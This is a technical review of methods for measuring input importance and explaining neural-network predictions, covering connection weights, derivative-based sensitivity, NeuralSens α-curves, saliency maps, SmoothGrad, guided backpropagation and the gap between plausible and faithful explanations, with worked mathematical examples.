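In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on one task, predicting the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat characteristics.

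| Method | What it does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PaD | Computes derivatives of the output | Most useful, with the most complete results |
| Profile | Varies one input while the others stay at fixed values | Second, because it shows the shape of each effect |
| Perturb | Disturbs one input | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Weights | Combines the connection weights | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Improved stepwise a | Removes one input and its weights from the trained network | Does not separate the contributions enough |
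| Improved stepwise b | Fixes one input at its mean in the trained network | Identical results to the other improved method |
| Classical stepwise | Adds or removes inputs one at a time and compares the errors | Poorest |

The comparison is seriously weakened because nobody knew how important each variable really was to the trout. Gevrey and colleagues could judge whether a method gave stable and detailed results, but not whether its ranking was correct. Dimopoulos and Lek had also helped develop the two methods that performed best.

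### The case for connection weights

In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) responded with simulated data. They defined the numerical relationships themselves, so they knew the true order of importance. They repeated the simulation many times and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one.

The connection weight approach performed best, with an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables in the right order. The others identified the first few at best. Garson's algorithm, the most popular method in ecology at the time, came last.

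Both of these methods use only the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, let w_he be the weight from input e to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from that unit to the output. The connection weight score is Σ_h v_h w_he. Garson's algorithm uses absolute values instead, so it ignores whether two paths reinforce or cancel each other, and scales the result relative to the other inputs. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of such measures, contrasts weight-based methods with derivative-based ones and derives several relationships between them. For the connection weight score, the relationship is easy to see from the chain rule:

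∂f/∂x_e = Σ_h v_h φ′(z_h) w_he

Here φ′(z_h) is the slope of the activation function at hidden unit h. The connection weight score is therefore the derivative the network would have if every slope were 1. If the hidden units all stay in the nearly linear part of their activation function, the score and the actual derivative agree up to a constant factor.

Otherwise the two measures can disagree completely. For example, two ReLU units can compute |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The connection weight score is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, although x alone determines the output, while the mean squared sensitivity is 1. The connection weight score can also be too high. If a network's input x never exceeds 1, adding 10·ReLU(x − 100) to the network changes no predictions, because the new unit never activates, but it raises the connection weight score for x by 10.

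Pizarroso and colleagues raise essentially this objection in the *NeuralSens* documentation, where they say that the methods of Garson and Olden account for the weights but not the activation functions or the input values. A simulation can expose the problem only if it contains relationships that rise in one place and fall in another. The cancellation may even have helped in the 2004 test. A small bump that a ReLU network fits to noise, such as ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2), has a connection weight score of 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, but it adds to the mean squared sensitivity.

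Olden and colleagues compared each ranking with the relationships that generated the data, but a derivative describes the trained network. If the network has learned the wrong relationship, a ranking that describes the network correctly will score poorly. The test is therefore fair for an ecologist who wants to learn about trout, but not for someone who wants to check the model.

Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, also used simulated data with known relationships to assess a method that randomises each input in turn to measure how much the network relies on it. No method is generally accepted. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) uses connection weights to rank molecular measurements, but notes that no importance method is a gold standard. Garson's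 algorithm is also still used, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (2026).

### NeuralSens and α-curves

Current software that ranks inputs by their derivatives largely follows designs from the 1990s. *NeuralSens* reports the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives, along with a "mean squared sensitivity" that is actually the square root of the mean square. Taking the root preserves the ranking but changes the ratios between scores. If one input's derivative is twice another's, its score is twice as high with the root and four times as high without it.

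Any single summary doesn't show how the derivatives vary across the data. Suppose input A has a derivative of 1 at all 100 examples, while input B has a derivative of 8 at one example and 0 at the other 99. Their root mean squares are similar, 1 and 0.8, even though A has a nonzero derivative at every example and B at only one.

The 2023 paper by Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues deals with this by plotting a whole family of averages, called an α-curve:

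M_α = [(1/N) Σ_j |d_je|^α]^(1/α)

At α = 1 this measure is the mean absolute derivative, at α = 2 it is the root mean square, and as α grows it approaches the maximum. The curve for A stays flat at 1, while the curve for B rises from 0.08 toward 8 and crosses A's at about α = 2.2. A steep rise therefore means that an input matters a great deal in a small part of the data.

The paper also interprets each average as a measure of how far the predictions can move when one input changes by small amounts across the data set. Total movement here is the square root of the sum of the squared movements. If the change at each example has the same limit, the largest total movement is proportional to the root mean square of the sensitivities. If the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes instead, the largest movement comes from changing only the most sensitive example, and it is proportional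 to the maximum sensitivity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives* (Pizarroso Gonzalo, 2023) applies these tools to models of air pollution, Parkinson's disease and the remaining life of aircraft engines.

### How large is large enough?

Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, rank inputs by the root mean square, scaled so that the scores add up to 100. They tested this on 10,000 simulated observations from

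Y = cos(X₁) + sin(X₂) + 2X₃ + X₄ + 0.01X₅ + noise

in which all five inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The network had two hidden layers and fitted the data well. X₃ scored about twice as high as X₄, X₁ and X₂ scored about the same, and X₅ was negligible. Horel and colleagues call all of this intuitive.

The tie between X₁ and X₂ depends on the measure, however. The exact root mean square derivatives are close, at 0.66 for X₁'s cosine term and 0.75 for X₂'s sine term, but the sine adds more than twice as much variance to Y (0.43, compared with 0.20 for the cosine). The cosine is nearly flat around zero, where most of the data are, and much of its squared derivative comes from values further out.

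Horel and colleagues also trained a network on 25,000 records of credit card customers, with 23 inputs, to predict who would default. They ranked the inputs using the network's derivatives and compared the result with the ranking from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each prediction. Four of the top five inputs were the same, and recent repayment status came first in both lists. Computing the derivatives took half a second, while LIME took six hours. A decision tree and a logistic regression trained on the same data gave similar top inputs. This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because the correct ranking isn't known.

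A trained network almost never has a derivative of exactly zero for a useless input, so a user also needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. Horel and Giesecke developed a significance test for this in regression networks with one hidden layer. The null hypothesis is that the true relationship does not depend on the input, so the true mean squared derivative is zero. Under this hypothesis and some technical conditions, the test statistic follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions when the sample is large. The user rejects the hypothesis if the observed value is implausibly large under that distribution.

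The test checks whether an effect exists, not how large it is. With enough data, X₅ in the simulation would be statistically significant, even though it accounts for only about 0.002% of the variance of Y.

### What the mean square guarantees

The mean squared sensitivity does have a firm mathematical link to variance, which Sobol' and Kucherenko established. Suppose that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let V be the variance of the output and M_e the mean squared sensitivity to input e, averaged over the whole distribution. Define the input's total share T_e as the fraction of V that remains, on average, once we know all the other inputs. It includes the variance that the input produces through interactions. Then

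T_e ≤ M_e / (π²V)

To prove this, we fix all the other inputs, so that the output becomes a function g of x_e alone. Poincaré's inequality implies that the variance of g on the interval from 0 to 1 is at most the average of g′² divided by π². (The curve cos(πx) reaches this limit.) Averaging over all values of the other inputs and dividing by V gives the result.

A small mean square therefore limits how much of the output's variance the input can account for. If V is 0.083 and M_e is 0.01, the limit is about 1.2%. The result also limits one measure of the network's reliance on x_e, the average squared change in the output when x_e is replaced with an independent random draw. That average is 2VT_e, which is at most about a fifth of M_e.

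A large mean square does not imply the reverse. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

The derivative for x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), and its mean square is about 50. For x₁ the mean square is 1. A ranking by derivatives therefore puts x₂ first by a factor of 50, but the sine term moves the output by at most 0.01 from the line. It contributes a variance of 0.00005, about 0.06% of the total, while x₁ contributes 0.083. The bound still holds but is uninformative here, because it only limits the share of x₂ to less than 6,000%.

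If the true relation were x₁, a network that learned this function instead would predict it to within 0.01 everywhere, but its ranking of the inputs would be reversed.

Even the informative half of the result can fail in practice, because software averages over a finite set of examples. Suppose that an output is 0 until x reaches 0.500, rises steadily to 1 at 0.501, and stays there. The true mean square of the gradient is 1,000. But there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 random examples falls in that narrow strip, and the computed value is then zero even though the input completely determines the output. The network in Klimasauskas's article could have the same problem because its borders are sharp.

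Derivatives can also mislead for inputs coded as 0 or 1. Horel and colleagues argue that derivatives suit such inputs because the network treats them as continuous, but the network's output can be flat at both 0 and 1 and rise only between them, where there are no data. Switching the input from one value to the other and comparing the two outputs is safer.

### Directions in which several inputs move

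Averaging each derivative separately also discards information about how inputs work together. The average gradient outer product keeps it. This is a square table G with one row and one column per input, in which the entry for inputs e and k is

G_ek = (1/N) Σ_j d_je d_jk

Averaging the products of each pair of partial derivatives over the data set gives a matrix whose diagonal entries are the mean squared sensitivities. The off-diagonal entries show whether two derivatives tend to have the same sign. For f = x₁ + x₂ and f = x₁ − x₂, both diagonal entries are 1, so a ranking based on them ranks the inputs equally for both functions. The off-diagonal entry is 1 for the sum and −1 for the difference.

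For any direction u, the product uᵀGu is the mean squared derivative along that direction. When both inputs rise together, u = (1, 1), and the product is 4 for the sum and 0 for the difference. The product is useful when inputs rarely change one at a time.

### Identical and correlated inputs

Suppose a data set records the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Standardising makes the two columns, x₁ and x₂, identical. If the output rises by 1 for each standard deviation of temperature, a network can represent this as ax₁ + bx₂ with any a and b that add up to 1.

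| a | b | Mean squared sensitivity to x₁ | Mean squared sensitivity to x₂ | Derivative when both rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 101 | −100 | 10,201 | 10,000 | 1 |

All three versions make the same prediction for every example, so they have the same training error. In simple gradient descent, each step changes a and b by the same amount because the two inputs always have the same value. The difference between a and b therefore stays at its random starting value. If training starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, it ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, with mean squares of 0.49 and 0.09. Swapping the starting values reverses the ranking.

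A network's accuracy does not determine its derivatives when the data do not vary along some directions in input space. This contradicts the *NeuralSens* documentation, in which Pizarroso and colleagues write that a sufficiently accurate network will have the same derivatives however it was built and trained.

Weight decay makes the ranking stable by favouring the even split, which has the smallest sum of squared weights, but the ranking is still misleading. An unrelated third input with a derivative of 0.8 has a mean square of 0.64. It ranks below temperature if the data set records temperature once, and above both copies if it records temperature twice. With ten copies, each has a mean square of 0.01. A rule that deletes every input below a gap in the ranking could remove all ten at once and leave the network with no temperature input. Deleting one input at a time and retraining after each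 deletion avoids this, because the remaining copies take over the deleted copy's weight.

Each of these derivatives describes the model correctly. In the third version, a small error in the Celsius reading alone would change the prediction greatly, as the derivative of 101 indicates. But the larger derivative doesn't mean that Celsius is more informative than Fahrenheit, and a copy with a derivative of zero can still be related to the outcome.

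Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated inputs behave in much the same way. If two standardised inputs typically differ by 0.01, changing the split from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) alters a typical prediction by only 0.005. The training data hardly penalise such a change, although it cuts the mean squared sensitivity to the first input by three quarters. (An input that serves to cancel noise in another one causes a different problem, which comes up with the mathematical results.)

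Retraining from several random starts can show that a ranking is unstable, but it can't expose the stable, misleading rankings that weight decay produces. Shapley regression values average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Horel and colleagues describe them as particularly robust to correlated inputs, but too slow to compute when there are many inputs. A faster option is to group strongly correlated inputs and report the derivative for moving the whole group together. In the temperature example, that derivative is 1 for every split.

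## Explaining single predictions: agreement with expert knowledge and object locations

A ranking of inputs over a whole data set describes how a model behaves on average, which may be a poor guide to a single prediction. For example, a chemist whose model flags a compound as dangerous wants to know which part of that compound is responsible. Researchers therefore began to report the derivatives for individual cases, and displayed them as images when the inputs were pixels.

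Researchers usually have no correct list of the inputs that are important to a single prediction, so most early tests compared the derivatives with something people already knew, such as textbook chemistry or the position of an object in a photograph. An explanation that agrees with what people expect is *plausible*, but it is harder to check whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

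### Brain scans

*Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995), an early paper to use the name "saliency map" for neural networks, still summarised a whole data set. The networks were trained on PET scans, which measure activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. There were two sets of 64 scans, each made by scanning eight people eight times. In one set, people moved their eyes at different rates, and the network predicted the rate. In the other, people rested during four scans and did a finger-movement task during the other four, and the network distinguished the two conditions.

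The saliency of a voxel, in this paper, is the change in training error when someone removes that voxel. This is a measure of reliance, whereas later saliency maps show sensitivity. Ideally one would retrain the network after each removal, but there were 34,863 voxels, so Mørch and colleagues left the weights alone and used an approximation based on derivatives. Let r_j be the target minus the prediction for scan j, x_je the amount by which voxel e differs from its average over the scans, and d_je the derivative of the output with respect to that voxel. Resetting the voxel to its average changes the prediction by about −x_je d_je, so half the total squared error changes by about

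Σ_j [ r_j x_je d_je + ½ (x_je d_je)² ]

The first term alone gave maps that looked almost identical to the exact maps, which were computed without retraining. In a test at nine resolutions, the approximation improved as the number of voxels grew. This makes sense because each voxel carries less of the signal when there are many of them, and derivatives approximate small changes accurately.

For eye movements, the largest cluster of salient voxels was in the visual cortex. For finger movements, the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex, which helps control motion. A neurologist would expect these regions, and two other methods of analysis had given similar results on the eye-movement scans. The maps were therefore plausible, but nobody checked separately which voxels the networks needed.

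### One explanation for each case

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined an explanation for a single case. Their explanation vector is the gradient of the probability p that the classifier gives to a class, taken at the case x₀:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

Their main classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to the training examples, but the definition works for any model that outputs a differentiable probability. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth approximation of the classifier and differentiated that instead.

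One of their examples separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than versicolor and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so larger petals would make a setosa flower look more like versicolor but a virginica flower look less like it. An average over both species would partly cancel these effects.

Brain researchers had the same problem. In 2012, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues pointed out in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* that earlier brain maps had used squared derivatives to avoid cancellation, and that squaring loses the signs. They set a deliberately awkward task using scans of six people who watched checkerboard patterns. One class contained scans taken while a pattern was on both halves of the screen or neither, and the other contained scans taken while a pattern was on just one half.

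To see the difficulty, let a be 1 if the brain region for the left half is active and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the right half. The function a + b − 2ab gives 0 for the first class and 1 for the second. Its derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b, which is 1 when the other region is inactive and −1 when it is active. This derivative averages to zero over all four conditions, even though the classes can't be distinguished without a. Rasmussen and colleagues proposed grouping similar cases and drawing a signed map for each group, as a compromise between one map for everything and one map for each scan.

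### Toxic substructures

Baehrens and colleagues ran their main test on 6,512 chemical compounds with known results in the Ames test, a standard laboratory test for substances that cause mutations in DNA. The model's inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures. After training on 2,000 compounds, the model ranked a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one about 84% of the time. The researchers then computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512 compounds.

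Chemists had already published a list of toxicophores, which are substructures that tend to make a compound mutagenic, and of detoxifying substructures, which counteract them. The 142 inputs included ten toxicophores and five detoxifying substructures, but the model had no information about which these were. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all the inputs by their average derivative, with the most positive first. Nine of the ten toxicophores were near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138. A random order would give each group a mean rank of about 71.5, and if all five detoxifying substructures had ranked last, their mean rank would have been 140.

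The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, came 81st. Very few compounds in the data contain it, and Baehrens and colleagues explain that too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect. If so, the derivative correctly described a model that was wrong about chemistry.

The average ranking summarizes a data set, but the individual derivatives revealed an exception to it. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, usually make a compound mutagenic, and their derivatives were positive in nearly all the non-steroid compounds that contained them. In steroids, their derivatives were just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides lack their usual effect in steroids. The derivatives also suggested that another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, has a weaker effect in steroids. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical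 literature, so it was a new hypothesis for chemists to test.

This is better evidence than the brain maps provide. The list of toxicophores existed beforehand, the test checked the sign of each effect as well as its size, and the steroid exception would be hard to get by luck. So the model must have learned a good deal of real chemistry, and the derivatives must have revealed it.

Still, a table of how often compounds with each substructure are mutagenic might have produced a similar ranking without any model. Derivatives can also fail such a test because the model is wrong, as in the simulation by Olden and colleagues. Users most need an explanation when the model may have learned something false, and if it has, an explanation that agrees with chemists would be a bad sign.

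### Where the gradient vanishes

Baehrens and colleagues also describe a case in which their method fails. The data form three clusters in a row from left to right, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal coordinate x₁ matters. A function with this shape is

p = exp(−x₁²)

At the centre of the middle cluster, x₁ = 0 and p = 1. The derivative with respect to x₁, −2x₁ exp(−x₁²), is zero there because p is at its peak. The derivative with respect to the vertical coordinate x₂ is also zero, so the gradient doesn't distinguish x₁, which determines the class, from x₂, which has no effect. Yet moving x₁ to 2 would reduce p to about 0.02. The gradient is therefore uninformative for the most typical member of the class.

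They suggest using second derivatives at such points. In this example, the second derivative is −2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which shows that x₁ matters but gives no direction, since changing x₁ either way lowers p. If the probability is flat around the point, the second derivatives are zero too. *Integrated gradients*, a later method that averages derivatives along a path from a reference input, is partly a response to this problem and is discussed with the mathematical results.

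### Saliency maps for photographs

Simonyan and colleagues brought the single-case gradient to large image classifiers. As described earlier, they treated the input gradient w as the weights of a linear approximation to the class score. A colour picture has three derivatives at every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The map shows the largest of the three in absolute value:

M_ij = max over c of |w_ijc|

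If the derivatives at a pixel are 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, the map shows 0.5. It doesn't show which colour matters, or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

They interpret a bright pixel as one that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot, which is what a derivative measures. They add that "one can expect" such pixels to lie on the object. This is an assumption about what the network has learned, and they tested it in a 2013 competition that required a box around the main object in each photograph.

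Their network had learned only from class labels. To get a box from a map, they took the brightest 5% of its pixels as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's. A standard colour segmentation program then divided the whole picture into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of object. They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

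The method failed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes. The method did better than the group's entry from the year before, which had also trained on boxes and failed on 50.0% of the same data. Some of the failures came from misclassification rather than the maps, since the network's five guesses missed the correct class in 17.7% of validation images.

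This is an impressive result for a single backward pass through a network trained without bounding boxes. It shows that the large derivatives often fall on or near the object. But the result also depended heavily on the colour segmentation. Simonyan and colleagues used it because they suspected that a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head. A few correctly placed pixels may be enough for the program to find the rest. Photographs also tend to have their subject in the middle, and the paper doesn't report how well the program would do if it always started there.

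### Why the maps look noisy

The raw maps are usually speckled, with bright dots scattered across both the object and the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two possible reasons: the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the derivative might vary so quickly from one input to the next that its value at any single image means little.

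To support the second explanation, they gradually changed a photograph into a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a person, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives for that pixel changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* why depth can have this effect. They studied randomly initialized ReLU networks. At a typical input, half the units in each layer are on, and for two typical inputs a quarter are on for both. So only half the units that carry the gradient for one input also carry it for the other. Each layer therefore halves the correlation between the two gradients, which is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten. In plots along a line of inputs, the gradient of a 24-layer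 network looks like white noise.

Residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a copy of its input, keep far more of the correlation. With a standard form of rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. The analysis applies before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also concerns pairs of quite different inputs, while two nearly identical photographs would switch on most of the same units. The analysis describes how the gradient varies between images, which does not by itself explain why neighbouring pixels in a single map differ so much.

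Pooling and striding help explain the differences between neighbouring pixels. Image networks shrink their internal pictures from layer to layer. *Max-pooling* does this by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a window contains 1, 3, 2 and 0, the output is 3, and the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the position that held the 3 and zero to the other three. Averaging would send a quarter to each position.

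*Striding* moves a filter two or more positions at a time. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) explains that the backward pass then inserts zeros between the positions the filter visited and spreads the signal with the same filter weights. This can produce a periodic pattern. For example, when a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. In two dimensions, pixels receive one, two or four contributions.

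Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these effects by splitting gradient maps into coarse and fine patterns. In the image network ResNet50, the amount of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling step. It also jumped in an untrained ResNet50, so learned features cannot be the only cause. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the effect. Removing the fine detail from the gradients left the linear approximation of the network almost as accurate as before, and Muzellec and colleagues conclude that this detail is uninformative.

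Their remedy, FORGrad, filters out detail above a cut-off chosen separately for each network and attribution method. They scored the maps by adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance, deleting them from the full image in the same order, and comparing the class probabilities. On ResNet50, filtering raised the score of plain gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28. However, they had chosen the cut-off to maximise this score, although on different images. A second measure of faithfulness didn't improve (0.40 before, 0.39 after).

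Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that the speckle reflects the network's real dependence on fine detail, which comes from the sharp corner in the ReLU function. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how far that corner was rounded off. On four data sets, networks with sharper corners had more fine detail in their gradient maps. In one network, rounding the corner cut their measure of fine detail from 0.390 to 0.202 without any filtering of the map.

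These explanations are compatible, since pooling and sharp activations can both add detail. Training also affects gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to fool them, often have sharper and sparser gradients.

The speckle is part of the correctly calculated gradient. Suppose a max-pooling window contains 0.50 and 0.49. The derivative of the window's output is 1 for the first value and 0 for the second, and both are correct for very small changes. But raising the second value by 0.02 would make it the larger one, and it would start to affect the output. The speckle therefore belongs in a map of sensitivity. A user who wants to know the effects of larger changes has a reason to smooth the map, but the smoothed map then needs its own test.

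Vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and exchange information between them, produce maps with a different kind of noise. FORGrad improved the maps less for these networks. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) attribute structured artefacts in the maps to the division into patches and to how the network routes information between them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that the gradient maps of one of these models, Swin, have a texture that lines up with the windows in which it processes the image, though this was observed by eye.

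### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k)

Here M is the gradient, and each ε_k adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The method needs one backward pass per copy. In 2010, Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging the gradients in a small box around a case to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

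The function f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) from the previous section shows the effect of averaging. At x₂ = 0, the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, although x₂ can barely change the output. With noise of σ = 0.01 and enough copies, the average derivative for x₂ is practically zero, so x₁ correctly ranks first. Fifty copies are too few, because the derivative for x₂ varies between −10 and 10, and the average of 50 random values has a typical error of about 1, as large as the derivative for x₁.

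If the software takes absolute values before averaging, positive and negative values can't cancel, and the average for x₂ stays at about 6.4.

Sarpong and Commey point out that, with unlimited noisy copies, the signed average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each image is the average of the original network's outputs over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives a correct sensitivity for the blurred network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between this gradient and the original network's gradient the "explanation gap". They estimate it from the change in the amount of fine detail in the maps. This estimate is rough because two maps can have equally fine detail in different places. By this estimate, SmoothGrad changes the maps considerably for an ordinary ReLU network but very little for a network whose ReLUs have rounded corners.

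The noise can also produce images unlike any the network has seen. A black pixel already has the lowest possible value, so half the noisy copies push it below the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add more noise, and estimates their share at up to 12.62%.

Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also produces cleaner maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad works best. This fits Bishop's 1995 result that training with noise acts as a penalty on derivatives. The two methods affect the user differently, though, because training noise changes the model, while SmoothGrad changes only the map.

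### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces a cleaner map by changing the rules of the backward pass. It builds on the "deconvolution" approach of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which sends signals backwards from a unit to the image to show what activates the unit. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that deconvolution worked poorly for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, and combined it with ordinary backpropagation.

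The methods differ in how they treat ReLU units. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal if the unit was off in the forward pass. Deconvolution blocks it if the backward signal is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case.

| Value entering the unit | Backward signal | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
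| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the negative signals removes the units that lower the score and leaves a much sharper map. This map is no longer a gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of one.

The small network from the first section shows the difference. At (3, 1), the backward signal is 1 at the first unit and −1 at the second, and the true gradient is (1, 1). Guided backpropagation blocks the −1 and returns (2, 1), as if the second unit did not exist. A user would conclude that the output is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, when it is equally sensitive to both.

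Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some photographs but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background. It was also the worst of the methods they compared at showing different regions for two objects in the same picture, such as a cat and a dog. It fails more seriously in the tests that randomise a network's weights.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

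Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye. They inspected 200 random images and preferred maps whose highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Later writers have used similar standards. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), for example, praises SmoothGrad maps for matching human expectations more closely.

This standard assumes that the network uses the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, but that map would score poorly. Choosing methods this way favours those that highlight the object whether or not the network uses it.

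How a map is displayed can make it more plausible without making it more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme derivatives can turn a map almost entirely black, and recommended capping values at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which can copy an object's outline into the map even if the gradient has no such outline. If black is coded as zero, this multiplication also prevents a black ball on a white background from appearing in the map.

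Even an unprocessed gradient can match the object while the network depends on something else. Suppose that w measures the amount of water in a picture and o the strength of the boat's outline, and that the score for "boat" is

s = 10 · min(w, 1) + 0.1 · o

A ReLU network can compute this as 10 · [ReLU(w) − ReLU(w − 1)] + 0.1 · o. In a picture with w = 3 and o = 1, the score is 10.1. The derivative is 0 for the water, because the score stops rising with w once w exceeds 1, and 0.1 for the outline. A saliency map would therefore highlight the boat but not the water. Yet erasing the boat lowers the score only to 10, while erasing the water lowers it to 0.1. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 would hardly change the map, since w would almost never fall below 1 in the noisy copies.

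The map's sensitivities are all correct, and a box drawn around its highlights would count as a success in the 2013 competition. Someone would have to change the water in the image to find out that the network relies on it.

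## What can be proved about input gradients

A few theorems show what a correct derivative implies. Other conclusions that people draw from it can be wrong, as in the boat example, and a function with one or two inputs is enough to demonstrate each kind of error.

### How far the gradient holds

The basic guarantee is Taylor's theorem. Suppose that the gradient of f changes by at most K for each unit of distance moved in input space. Then for any change δ to the input,

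|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ ½ K ‖δ‖²

Here ∇f(x)·δ is the sum of each derivative times the change in its input, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Halving the change halves the predicted effect but quarters the maximum error. So if the predicted effect isn't zero, the error is small compared with it once the change is small enough.

How small the step must be depends on K. For f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), K is 10,000. At x₂ = 0 the derivative for x₂ is 10, so the predicted effect of a step of 0.002 is 0.02, and the theorem's bound on the error is also 0.02. For larger steps, the theorem does not guarantee that the output rises. K is rarely known for a deep network.

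A ReLU network has no such K, because its gradient jumps at the borders between regions. Within a region, however, the network is exactly linear and the error is zero. An input almost never lies on a border, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) points out, because the borders have fewer dimensions than the space around them. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to calculate the distance to the nearest border. If z_j is the value entering unit j, that distance is

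min over j of |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖

In the two-unit network from the first section, the values entering the units at (1, 1) are 2 and −1, and their gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 0). The distances from (1, 1) to the lines where these values are zero are therefore 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and 1. The network's gradient at (1, 1) gives the exact change in output for any input change shorter than 0.89.

A large network has a border for every unit, so the nearest one is likely to be very close to the input. But crossing it switches only one unit and may barely change the gradient. Lee and colleagues also train networks to have wider linear regions. They distinguish this from training a network to resist small disturbances, since a gradient can be both stable and large.

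### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example of a gradient that misses an important input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This is the vanishing gradient problem that Baehrens and colleagues described, except that here the second derivative is also zero.

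The zero is the right sensitivity. Someone who objects to it wants a contribution, which requires a reference input x′ to measure from. The simplest attempt uses the gradient at x to estimate the whole difference between the two outputs:

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

Setting the reference x′ to zero gives the products from the first section, a method called *gradient times input*. The reference is easy to overlook because it no longer appears in the formula. If the software standardises the inputs first, zero is the average of the data, so the same method on the same model measures contributions from that average instead of from a raw input of zero.

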